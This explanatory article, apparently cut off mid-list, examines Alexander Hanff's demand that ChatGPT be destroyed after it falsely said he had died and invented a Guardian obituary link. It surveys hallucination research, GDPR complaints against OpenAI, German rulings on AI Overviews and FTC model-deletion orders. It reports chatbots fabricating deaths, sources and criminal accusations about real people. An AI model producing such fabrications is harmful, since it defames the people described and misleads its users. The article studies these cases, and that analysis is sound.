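# Alexander Hanff's call for ChatGPT to be destroyed, and the deletion of unlawfully trained models

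## What ChatGPT said about Hanff and what he demanded

In March 2023 Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and privacy campaigner, called for the destruction of ChatGPT, the chatbot run by the American company OpenAI. In an essay for the technology news site The Register, he reported that ChatGPT had described him as dead and then invented an obituary as proof. He later wrote to OpenAI and demanded that it delete the models behind the service. His demand resembles an order that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has used since 2019 to make companies destroy models built with wrongly obtained data.

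Hanff had campaigned on privacy long before he called for ChatGPT to be destroyed. According to *Alexander Hanff, CIPP/E, CIPT, FIP*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, he moved into policy work in 2008, led the electronic privacy portfolio at the campaign group Privacy International for three years, and was directly involved in developing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Before moving into policy, he had campaigned against the ad-tracking firm Phorm. The British internet provider BT had secretly tested Phorm's system on its own customers, according to ISPreview's *Alexander Hanff Anti-Phorm Interview*.

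ChatGPT runs on large language models, which are programs trained on large bodies of text to predict what text comes next. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. To answer a question, the model predicts a likely next piece of text, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. Christakis (2024) stresses in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* that the model keeps no separate, retrievable record for each person, so there was never an entry for Alexander Hanff that someone at OpenAI could open and correct. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination, or more plainly a fabrication.

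European law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes false information, so a report that a living man is dead is his personal data. The GDPR's accuracy principle requires organisations to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data once they learn of it. The text used to train these models is full of personal data because developers gathered it by copying web pages in bulk. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* calls this practice indiscriminate scraping.

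### The exchange

Hanff stressed that he had never used ChatGPT before, so nothing he had typed earlier could have influenced the answer. His first question was "Please tell me who is Alexander Hanff." John Naughton, an Observer columnist who quoted the passage on his blog Memex, thought Hanff's essay extraordinary. Hanff judged three paragraphs of ChatGPT's reply "not terrible". It wrongly said he was born in London in 1971 (he comes from the other end of the country), but it described his career as a privacy technologist correctly, and he found the account rather flattering.

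ChatGPT began its last paragraph with "Tragically, Hanff passed away in 2019 at the age of 48," and went on to praise the legacy he had left to people working on digital privacy.

The false age agrees with the false birth year, since someone born in 1971 turns 48 in 2019. A reader who did not know Hanff would have found nothing in the text to suggest an error.

When Hanff pressed for evidence, ChatGPT named newspapers that had supposedly reported his death, including the Guardian, and eventually gave a web address for a Guardian obituary. Hanff searched for the obituaries and found none. Naughton tried the Guardian address, which was correctly formatted but did not lead to a page.

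For Hanff, the fabricated source turned a bad answer into a scandal. A wrong date of death could come from confusing two people with the same name, but a web address for an article nobody wrote is harder to explain that way. He treated it as deceit because ChatGPT had invented a source when asked to back up a falsehood.

The account of the conversation is Hanff's own, and nobody can rerun it now, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day. But there is little reason to doubt him. InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by “The Guardian”* reported that the Guardian itself soon found ChatGPT citing articles the paper had never published. In *Adventures in AI*, Frank Dillon (2023) tells almost the same story as Hanff. He asked ChatGPT to appraise his journalism for the Irish Times. It wrote some 250 words praising his clear prose and his readiness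 to criticise government policy, then closed with a summary that described his career in the past tense, which he took to imply that he was dead.

How common this was is much less clear. Christakis, who cites Hanff's essay as his example of a person wrongly shown as deceased, calls such incidents exceptional and infrequent. Press coverage can't show how common they were, because the reported cases come from people who thought to look themselves up and had somewhere to publish the result.

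### The argument for destruction

The essay goes from this episode to a very large demand. Set out as premises and conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. OpenAI holds data about Hanff without following the rules on personal data.
2. Either OpenAI never applied the ethical frameworks said to govern ChatGPT, or those frameworks do not work.
3. False reports like the one about his death could cost people jobs, loans or worse.
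4. So ChatGPT "is, or can be manipulated into being, malevolent".
5. So the right thing to do with it is to destroy it.

Part of the first premise is easy to establish. OpenAI must have trained its model on text about Hanff, since nobody could guess a career in privacy technology from his name. Whether the finished model *holds* data about him is a harder question, and European regulators disagree about it. In July 2024 the data protection authority of Hamburg, which enforces the GDPR there, argued that large language models contain no personal data. According to Christakis's account of its reasoning, training breaks text into fragments, turns the fragments into numbers, and keeps only general patterns drawn from the whole body of text, without the link to particular people. The model then generates new output, whereas a database would look up a stored record. Researchers can sometimes extract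 personal details from a model by attacking it, but the attacks take skill and time that an ordinary user lacks. The authority reads European case law as excluding means of identification that require disproportionate effort.

On the Hamburg view, Hanff could have asked OpenAI to correct or erase what ChatGPT produced about him, but he would have had no claim against the model itself. Critics reply that a model that outputs personal data must contain it, at least for facts repeated very often on the web, such as Donald Trump's date of birth. Others argue that the effect on people is what matters, whatever form the information takes inside the model. Christakis considers the question open and suspects that the answer depends on the safeguards each model's developer used in training.

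Hanff's case is a problem for both sides. The career summary was largely right, and it is hard to see how a model with nothing about him in it could have produced it, which supports the critics. But the false report of his death apparently appeared in no source, so a search of OpenAI's training text for it would probably have found nothing to erase. An order to delete the data OpenAI held about Hanff would therefore have targeted mostly the true part of the answer.

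The second premise omits a third option, that OpenAI might have applied its ethical rules and made false answers rarer without eliminating them. One invented death shows that the safeguards are imperfect, but not whether they help. Judging that would require knowing how often ChatGPT gave false information about people with and without the safeguards.

The third premise involves both what happened to Hanff and what he feared could happen. ChatGPT told him, in private, that he was dead, and gave him a fake link. He did not lose work over it. He imagined a recruiter who checks a candidate's name with ChatGPT and drops the application, and a lender who turns down a mortgage for the same reason. For either to happen, the firm would have to rely on a chatbot for vetting, the chatbot would have to be wrong about that particular applicant, and nobody could notice the error even though the applicant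 was still answering email.

That last step is less reassuring than it sounds, since an employer might well decide that the living applicant is the impostor. Other people soon had worse complaints than Hanff's, and *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) lists several. The Australian mayor Brian Hood turned to defamation law after ChatGPT named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal. Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, found that it had accused him of sexual harassment, apparently without basis. In another case, a convicted terrorist's crimes were attributed to a technology expert with the same name. Such an accusation can damage a person as soon as a stranger reads it, and the harm doesn't depend on a careless recruiter, so these cases support Hanff's premise better than his own does.

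Hanff's argument is weakest where he calls ChatGPT "malevolent". The word ordinarily means wishing harm on someone, and nothing in the exchange shows a wish. Naughton recommended Hanff's essay in a post that also linked to his own Observer column from the day before, in which he called the human habit of reading such programs in human terms "daft". Hanff's second option, that ChatGPT "can be manipulated into being" malevolent, is a much weaker claim, but it would also condemn a great many general-purpose tools. It also fits poorly with his evidence, since by his own account he manipulated nothing and asked only one polite question.

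A charitable reader could replace "malevolent" with "dangerous". The argument would then be about product safety and would no longer depend on what, if anything, goes on inside the machine. But it would still not explain why a dangerous product should be destroyed. Regulators recall dangerous products, restrict them, or order repairs far more often than they abolish them, so Hanff needs a reason to think that nothing milder would work. The fake obituary might provide one if these models invent facts because of how they are designed and no repair can fix that.

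### What he did and did not ask OpenAI to do

Hanff is a data protection specialist, but his case against ChatGPT did not rest only on data protection. If OpenAI had had a lawful basis for every word it trained on, his first premise would fail, but his charges of danger and deceit would be unaffected, and he would presumably still have wanted ChatGPT gone. His demand resembles the FTC's remedy, but the essay mentions neither the FTC nor "disgorgement", the term American lawyers use for orders to give up what a company gained by wrongdoing, including models.

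In a 2023 post, Hanff announced that he had just sent OpenAI a cease and desist demand. He wanted OpenAI to "delete their GPT 3.5 and GPT 4 models in their entirety", remove his personal data from its training sets, and only then train again. He said this was to stop ChatGPT telling people that he is dead. The letter's wording is known second-hand, from a forum comment in which Arthur Besse quotes the post. The comment appears in the December 2024 thread *It's all made from our data, anyway, so it should be ours*, about a later article in which Hanff proposed public release instead of deletion. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so the letter must be later than the essay.

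Hanff wants ChatGPT destroyed in the essay because it is dangerous, while in the letter he wants two models destroyed because of the data used to train them. The letter would then allow OpenAI to build replacements without his data, so ChatGPT could have returned once the retraining was done. This remedy may not fit his complaint. If the model made up his death instead of copying the claim from somewhere, a successor trained without any text about him would contain less information about him and might still answer questions about him confidently.

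Besse also notes that the letter inspired the headline "OpenAI ordered to delete ChatGPT over false death claims", although no court had ordered anything. A cease and desist letter is a private demand, which its recipient can ignore until a court or regulator takes up the matter. Readers who learn of the story from that headline may wrongly think it set a legal precedent.

It is unknown whether OpenAI ever replied. Hanff's site, That Privacy Guy, lists no post about the letter or any reply. This is weak evidence, because most of the posts listed there concern much later events. Still, Hanff readily publishes his disputes. When he concluded that the desktop version of Claude, the AI model of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was silently installing a component into people's browsers, he announced a cease and desist with a 72-hour deadline. He lodged a formal complaint with Malta's data protection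 commissioner on 27 April 2026 and later wrote up the commissioner's correspondence in full. The site has no similar record of a dispute with OpenAI.

### Hanff's own use of AI

Hanff still uses language models. In 2026 he described on That Privacy Guy his own system, which runs around the clock in his office, mostly on Apple computers. It uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mainly from the Qwen family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. On top of them he has built 27 software agents that he calls "basically an AI workforce". A human reviews everything before it goes into production. The one model he regularly uses without running it himself is Claude, which does code and security reviews for internal development only, never for clients. Occasionally, when he needs a bigger model than his machines can hold, he rents computing power by the second.

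His reason is that client work is too confidential to send to an outside company, which might use the data as it pleases or have to hand it to a judge. This is sensible and consistent with two decades of warnings about relying on other people's servers. It also fits the wording of his 2023 essay, which was about ChatGPT and did not call for an end to language models in general.

Running a model at home is harder to reconcile with the essay's first premise. It protects what the user types into the model, but not the people whose data the developer collected for training. Privacy International's complaint about indiscriminate scraping applies to large language models generally, including those that anyone can download. If training on personal data without following the rules is a ground for destroying ChatGPT, Hanff would need to show that Alibaba followed them before exempting the Qwen models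 in his office.

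## Whether invented facts are a fault of the design

Hanff spent days searching the web for anything that could have led ChatGPT to report his death. In his essay *ChatGPT should be considered a malevolent AI and destroyed* (The Register, 2023), he writes that he found no article that stated or even hinted that he had died. If the claim had no source, the explanation must lie in how language models produce text.

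### How a model can report a death that never happened

Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the model that answered Hanff, so any explanation of its answer is a reconstruction. One fairly ordinary explanation is that the model followed the usual pattern of a biography, which is the likely reply when someone asks who he is. Written biographies tend to cover birth, career and achievements in that order, and very often end with a death and a line about the person's legacy. After three flattering paragraphs about Hanff's career, a death was a plausible continuation. The training text probably contained little to make it less likely, since articles about living people seldom mention that they are alive.

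Once the model had produced "Tragically, Hanff", it had to continue from there, and most sentences that start that way report a misfortune. The age of 48 fits the birth year because the birth year was already in the text the model was predicting from.

Hanff's later questions added to that text, which now included ChatGPT's statement that he had died. His question "How did he die?" took the death for granted. ChatGPT answered that the public reports gave no cause. When he asked how it knew, it cited the media, as people usually do when they explain how they heard of a public figure's death. Then he asked for a link. Guardian addresses follow a regular pattern of section, date and headline words, so a model trained on many of them can compose a new one as easily as it composes a sentence. In early 2023 ChatGPT had no web search, so it could not check whether the address worked.

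Hanff suspected something worse. He asked what else ChatGPT would do "to protect itself from being discovered as a liar". At best, this would explain the later answers. When ChatGPT first reported his death, it had no earlier lie to protect. A dead link is also a poor way to hide a lie, since the reader only has to click on it. Other people who asked ChatGPT about Hanff in their own conversations also learned that he was dead, so the model seems to have had a fairly stable tendency to produce this falsehood about him. (People who got a correct answer had less reason to tell him.)

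Hanff has since moved away from the idea. In his That Privacy Guy post *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world* (2026), he concedes that a language model "has no genuine idea why it produces what it produces". If that is right, ChatGPT's answers in 2023 can't show that it was covering its tracks.

Hanff also writes in his essay that ChatGPT stopped calling him dead because several people told it he was alive. A correction affects the rest of the same conversation, because it becomes part of the text the model continues, but it doesn't change the model's weights or carry over to a stranger's conversation. OpenAI could have used the corrections in later training, but the essay appeared within days of the exchange, which left little time for that. Chance, or an unrelated update by OpenAI, would explain the change equally well. Hanff later demanded that OpenAI delete two models to stop ChatGPT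 telling people he was dead, which also suggests that the corrections had not fixed the problem permanently.

### Why a model guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why the model guessed when it could have admitted ignorance. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. It attributes the guessing to what developers train models to do and how they grade them afterwards. It gives little weight to the fact that models write one word at a time, since human speakers do that too.

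Kalai and colleagues start with a base model, which is a model fresh from its first round of training, and assume that every statement in its training text was true. Any language model can crudely sort plausible statements into true and false if we count a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that the share of false statements a model generates is at least about twice the share it would sort wrongly, minus some corrections that are usually small. So where nothing in the text separates true from false, a base model will produce falsehoods.

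Birthdays are their standard example, because no pattern connects a name to a date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, then roughly a fifth of further birthday questions will concern people the text never covered. This is an old statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A base model that still answers those questions as readily as its training text would is picking from 365 dates. The error rate is therefore at least the share of facts that appear exactly once, minus:

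- 2/364, for the 364 wrong dates available for each person;
- a term that shrinks as the training set grows;
- a measure of how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text.

With a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the corrections come to about one percentage point, so the floor is about 19%.

ChatGPT got Hanff's birthplace and birth year wrong, and both are arbitrary facts of this kind. The false claim that he had died fits less well, because the birthday theorem assumes a question with one correct answer, and a living man has no date of death. The broader result about telling true statements from false ones does cover it, since a summary of a campaigner's career contains little that would show whether he is alive.

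The result also depends on calibration. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that fabrication is inevitable for anything beyond base models, although the title of an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), could suggest that it is. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never fabricate, but it would be badly calibrated and of little use as a chatbot.

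Developers train base models further before release, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication persists after this training because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a developer who wants high scores has a reason to build a model that guesses.

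"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests openly penalise mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. If a model has probability c of being right, answering earns c − (1−c) × t/(1−t) points on average, which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so "I don't know" is better. At 80% it earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering is better. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and gives the usual test, where even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point more on average than "I don't know".

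The arithmetic is correct, but the claim about real models is inferred from developers' incentives. To confirm it, someone would have to change how the main tests are scored and see whether developers then produced models that fabricate less.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, describes a possible mechanism for invented facts. The researchers traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. By default, the model declined to answer questions about people, but internal activity associated with familiar names suppressed that default. It declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, but made something up about him when the researchers artificially switched on the activity for familiar names. The model could also make things up without this intervention. When asked for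 a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write.

Hanff's name may have been familiar enough to ChatGPT to switch off its refusal to answer, even though the model had too little information about him to answer accurately. This is an inference from another company's later model, and nobody has traced how ChatGPT produced the answer he received.

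### How often models invent facts about people

In the measurement closest to Hanff's experience, from 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues split ChatGPT biographies into single claims and checked each against a knowledge source. The source supported only 58% of the claims, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). Giving the model relevant documents raised the figure to 66%. Unsupported claims are not always false, but a ChatGPT biography without any must have been unusual. False reports of death may still have been rare, as Christakis thought, even though smaller inventions were routine.

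*FactNet* (2026) includes a more direct test. It turns 2,000 sampled facts, 500 for each of four types, into simple questions such as when Albert Einstein was born. The models had to answer without looking anything up. On English questions about the relations of people and organisations, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 65.8% correctly and 31.7% wrongly, and declined 2.5%. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 93% of the time instead of declining, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026, so 31.7% is a poor estimate of how often current models answer wrongly.

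Models can do much worse on longer writing tasks. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared a model's account of a real woman's past with her records and found unsupported scenes on 96.7% of the days covered. This figure is weak evidence of how often a chatbot gives a wrong answer about someone, because a memoir, unlike a factual question, invites scene-setting, and records leave out most of what happens in a day.

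None of these figures measures how often models falsely say that someone has died, and some tests would be bad at finding such errors. One test in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) compares biographies of 524 computer scientists, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with facts that other researchers had collected. The test would count an invented death as an error only if it contradicted one of those facts.

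*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of how models misattribute academic papers, cites earlier work in which models did worse on facts from Wikipedia pages with fewer views. A model can therefore have good average accuracy across many people while doing badly on the lesser known. Hanff has had enough coverage for a model to write a confident biography of him, but far less than a head of state.

### Whether developers can repair it

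Fabrication follows from how developers train and score models, but developers can make it rarer. Kalai and colleagues' lower limit on the fabrication rate applies to a base model that gives answers about as often as they appear in its training text. Developers can get below that limit by training the model to decline when unsure, or by letting it look things up.

Both repairs have drawbacks. A model that declines more often will also withhold some correct answers, and one trained to admit ignorance may pad the admission. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a model whose answer to a question about an obscure artist began with an admission of ignorance and continued with general remarks about Japanese art. It also describes a training reward that divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer made up of one supported claim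 scores 1/2 and an answer made up of five scores 5/6, so adding true but irrelevant sentences raises the reward. In the same paper, the one significant gain from a training method called FactGRPO disappeared when the researchers changed a setting in the accuracy score.

Looking things up helps, but it introduces errors of its own. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes the case of a newspaper illustrator who drew a picture for a story about a three-year-old girl's disappearance in 1970. The newspaper credited the illustrator, and Google's AI summaries, which draw on web pages, then named the illustrator as the girl's alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected the error.

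A lower average error rate would have been little comfort to the illustrator. If developers cut the error rate on questions about people to one in 10,000, a service that answers ten million such questions a day would still give a thousand false answers daily. Those errors would not be spread evenly across people. If a model consistently tends to generate the false claim that one man is dead, that claim may appear whenever someone looks him up, even if its answers about everyone else are accurate.

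So the fake obituary does not justify Hanff's call to destroy ChatGPT. It came from a design that rewards plausible guesses, and developers can change how strongly it rewards them. The obituary does support the narrower demand that a company be able to stop a specific falsehood about a person when that person complains.

### False statements under European law

The GDPR's accuracy principle comes close to that demand. It requires only reasonable steps, so not every false sentence is a breach, but a company cannot answer a complaint about one person's data by citing a low average error rate. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, has filed two complaints against OpenAI under the principle.

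Noyb's complaint of April 2024 concerned a date of birth. Noyb did not name the complainant, but Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. According to the complaint, he asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT giving a wrong date for him, and OpenAI told him this was impossible. Noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed where the date came from. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that the case was not its alone to handle, and the Irish Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The log records no later step, and noyb still listed the case as pending around the end of that year.

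In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children. Fortune (2025) reported that the answer mixed this invention with his real home town and the correct number of sons. True details like these make such answers convincing, and the largely correct summary of Hanff's career had the same effect. Journalists at The Decoder could not reproduce the answer in ChatGPT or four rival chatbots, but they had not seen Holmen's earlier prompts, which they said might have influenced it.

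OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that web search had since improved its accuracy, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Noyb agreed that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer but maintained that the false information was still in the system, Dawn (2025) reported. This repeats the Hamburg dispute over whether a model holds personal data, because if it holds none, it contains nothing to correct. Noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. The Irish commission now leads this case as well, although noyb (2025) argued in the complaint that OpenAI's Irish office was probably a formality and did not control the model. In November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

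A German court acted faster, though under different law. In LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26, the Munich Regional Court I granted most of the interim injunction sought by two Munich publishers. They had found that searching for one company's name with "scam", a word Google's autocomplete suggested, brought up an AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results. The overview linked the publishers to subscription traps and dubious firms.

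Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, dated the ruling 12 June, but the official text is dated 28 May. Google announced an appeal, so the ruling was not final in June, and no outcome has been reported since.

The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the chance to check a statement does not excuse whoever makes it, and that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check it. The offending text had gone by the time of the ruling, but the court still saw a risk that the algorithms would produce it again.

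The German rule the court applied requires no fault, so the court did not have to decide whether the design was faulty. It also did not interpret the GDPR, which protects living people, not companies. Hanff would have to bring a different claim.

Four days later a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about AI Overviews that recommended cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every summary as the provider's own statement could encourage excessive moderation. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), from another firm, says the two rulings don't necessarily conflict, because the Berlin summaries stayed close to their sources and the Munich ones went beyond them. That seems the better reading, and it would group an invented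 obituary with the Munich summaries.

Hanff welcomed the Munich ruling in his June 2026 post, which also gives the date as 12 June. He acknowledges the appeal and that the case did not concern chatbots, but thinks the ruling applies even more strongly to them because they write whole paragraphs of their own. This is plausible but not settled. The court relied partly on the lack of any hint that the overview might be unreliable, whereas ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes. Noyb calls that warning inadequate, and a court might agree.

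He also overstates the role of one passage he quotes, the court's remark that the overview was the result of an algorithm and not of anyone's conviction. He presents it as part of the finding that Google is responsible, but the court had already held Google responsible by that point. It made the remark while weighing the company's right to free expression, which counted for less because no person at Google had formed the opinion.

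Even so, the ruling gives Hanff a better argument than his essay did, since a company can be responsible for a false statement even if the machine isn't malevolent. The remedy was much smaller than the one he wanted in 2023. The court ordered Google to stop making the listed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but ordered no action against the model.

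## Who can order a model deleted

Hanff needed an authority to order OpenAI to delete its models. That would be the FTC in the United States or a data protection authority in Europe. The European authorities' powers were written to cover records, but might extend to models.

### From money to models

In law, disgorgement takes away the profit a wrongdoer made, even if nobody lost the same amount. It differs from damages, which compensate a victim, and from a fine, which punishes the wrongdoer.

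An order to give up unlawful profits can extend to a model if the model is treated as part of the profit. Otherwise, a company that trains a face recognition system on photos it had no right to use can delete the photos and keep the system. For years the FTC let this happen. When it settled with the photo app company Everalbum in 2021, Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the deletion of the company's models a "course correction", JD Supra reported. An earlier settlement with Google and YouTube over children's data had not required them to give up technology built from that data.

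The FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices and lets the Commission order a company to stop them, but it does not mention models. In *Opinion of the Commission*, the 2019 decision against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, Commissioner Noah Phillips relied on that power and on Supreme Court cases that allow an order broad enough to prevent similar conduct. He described the clause on destroying algorithms in one sentence and gave no separate argument for it.

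The FTC can also ask a federal court for an injunction under section 13(b) of the Act. In April 2021 the Supreme Court held, in AMG Capital Management v. FTC, that this section does not let the agency recover money, because it is meant to stop future conduct, not undo past wrongs. The ruling does not forbid an order to destroy a model, because that is not an order to pay. But a company could argue that taking away a model because of how it was built also tries to undo a past wrong, and the name "algorithmic disgorgement" lends some support to that argument. The FTC would presumably answer that the company profits from the deception again each time it uses the model.

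The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum contains the wording that later became usual. It defines "Affected Work Product" as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the company's app. Read literally, "in part" covers a model developed using even a single user's photo. Everalbum had to destroy all Affected Work Product within 90 days and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep only what another legal obligation required, such as evidence in a pending lawsuit.

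### Five orders

Cambridge Analytica wanted to predict American voters' personalities from the Facebook pages they liked. It worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, whose app paid people a few dollars to answer a survey and share their Facebook data. At first, half of them refused to share the data. The app then displayed a promise not to download their names or anything else that could identify them. In fact, it collected their Facebook IDs, which lead to their profiles. The app also harvested data on 50 to 65 million friends of its roughly 250,000 to 270,000 users. Kogan trained an algorithm on the users' survey answers and likes, then used it to score the personalities of the friends, who had not taken the survey.

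The FTC's *Final Order* of 25 November 2019 gave Cambridge Analytica ten days from the order's effective date to destroy the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it. This order is more than a year older than the Everalbum order, which lawyers sometimes describe as the first of its kind. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint.

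Everalbum's app, Ever, stored people's photos. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they chose it, but switched it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos within 30 days. It could keep the numerical description of a user's face if the user agreed within 90 days, but it had to destroy the models whatever its users decided.

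The next two cases concerned children. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged children under 13 to pose as older, which let the companies collect their data without a parent's permission. Hundreds later changed their birth dates to show their real ages and kept their access. A court approved a settlement on 3 March 2022 that included a $1.5 million penalty. The companies had 90 days to destroy any models built with the children's data, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

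The FTC alleged that Edmodo, which ran online classrooms, used pupils' data for advertising and left schools to obtain parents' consent without giving them the information they needed. In *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* (2023), a federal court in California gave the company 60 days to destroy data it held without consent and 90 days to destroy the models trained on it. By then Edmodo had suspended its American operations and could not afford its $6 million penalty, which the court suspended. The FTC did not identify any particular model that Edmodo had trained in its announcement, so it is hard to know whether the company lost anything through the order to destroy models.

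The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the closest of the five to Hanff's complaint, because the main harm came from incorrect output about people. From 2012 to 2020 the company used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, some of which linked customers to people added to the database after incidents thousands of miles away. Employees then followed customers, searched them or called the police. Rite Aid had not checked the system's accuracy before using it.

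The December 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. It had 45 days to delete photos and videos and 60 days to instruct the third parties, according to the HIPAA Journal. The FTC dealt with the danger of an inaccurate system mainly through the temporary ban. As in the earlier cases, it tied deletion to the images rather than to the system's inaccuracy.

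None of these cases tested the remedy in court. Everalbum, WW, Edmodo and Rite Aid all agreed to their orders, and a judge who approves a settlement does not hear the parties argue over whether the FTC could have imposed it. Everalbum and Edmodo admitted no wrongdoing and gave up the right to challenge their orders. Cambridge Analytica did not agree to its order, but did not contest it either. If the FTC tried to make OpenAI destroy its main product, OpenAI would have a strong reason to fight, and the FTC would have to defend the remedy in court for the first time.

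The models were also very different from GPT-4. Kogan's algorithm scored personalities, and Everalbum's and Rite Aid's systems recognised faces. The disputed data came from a known source and was central to what each model did. In a general-purpose language model like GPT-4, any one person's data makes up a tiny share of the training text, and people use the model for many purposes unrelated to that person.

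### The FTC's retreat

The FTC has shown less interest in the remedy since the change of administration in 2025. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition models. The case looks much like the earlier ones, but the settlement required no deletion. On the day the FTC published it, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, also point to a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney that required no deletion.

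Clarifai said it had nevertheless destroyed three million photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but the company certified the deletion to the agency on 7 April, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reported. A company can evidently give up a twelve-year-old set of photos and the models built on it without much harm to its business, but this is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would do the same with a current product.

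The agency has also lost much of its independence from the White House. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court took up the case, Trump v. Slaughter, to consider whether a president may remove commissioners without cause. According to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026), the Commission had three vacant seats in August 2026 and two members, Meador and Chairman Andrew Ferguson, who are both Republicans.

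An FTC without members of the other party will probably follow the president's AI policy, which weighs against ordering deletion. The administration's AI Action Plan directs the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. The Commission has already cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*). A later president could easily reverse this policy.

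Hanff could complain to the FTC, but he could not compel it to act, and individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act. In July 2023 The Washington Post reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, partly over the kind of problem Hanff had, false statements that ChatGPT made about real people. The investigation does not appear to have led to an order to delete a model.

### The European route

The GDPR gives Hanff more options. Under Article 17 he can ask a company to erase his personal data, and it must do so if, for example, it has processed the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. He can also complain to a data protection authority, as noyb did for Schrems and Holmen. Article 58 lets the authority reprimand or fine a company, order it to make its processing lawful, restrict or ban the processing, and order the erasure of personal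 data. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case from the Budapest district of Újpest, that an authority can order erasure even if nobody has requested it.

Both articles are about data, though, and neither mentions models. An order to erase Hanff's personal data covers the model's weights only if they contain that data. If they do not, as the Hamburg authority argued, he can complain about the training text and ChatGPT's answers, but a request for erasure does not cover the model itself.

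Ireland's Data Protection Commission took this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that coordinates the national authorities, in September 2024. The authorities had no common position. The answer came that December in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board considers that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

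- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training text from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through ordinary queries, whether or not they meant to.

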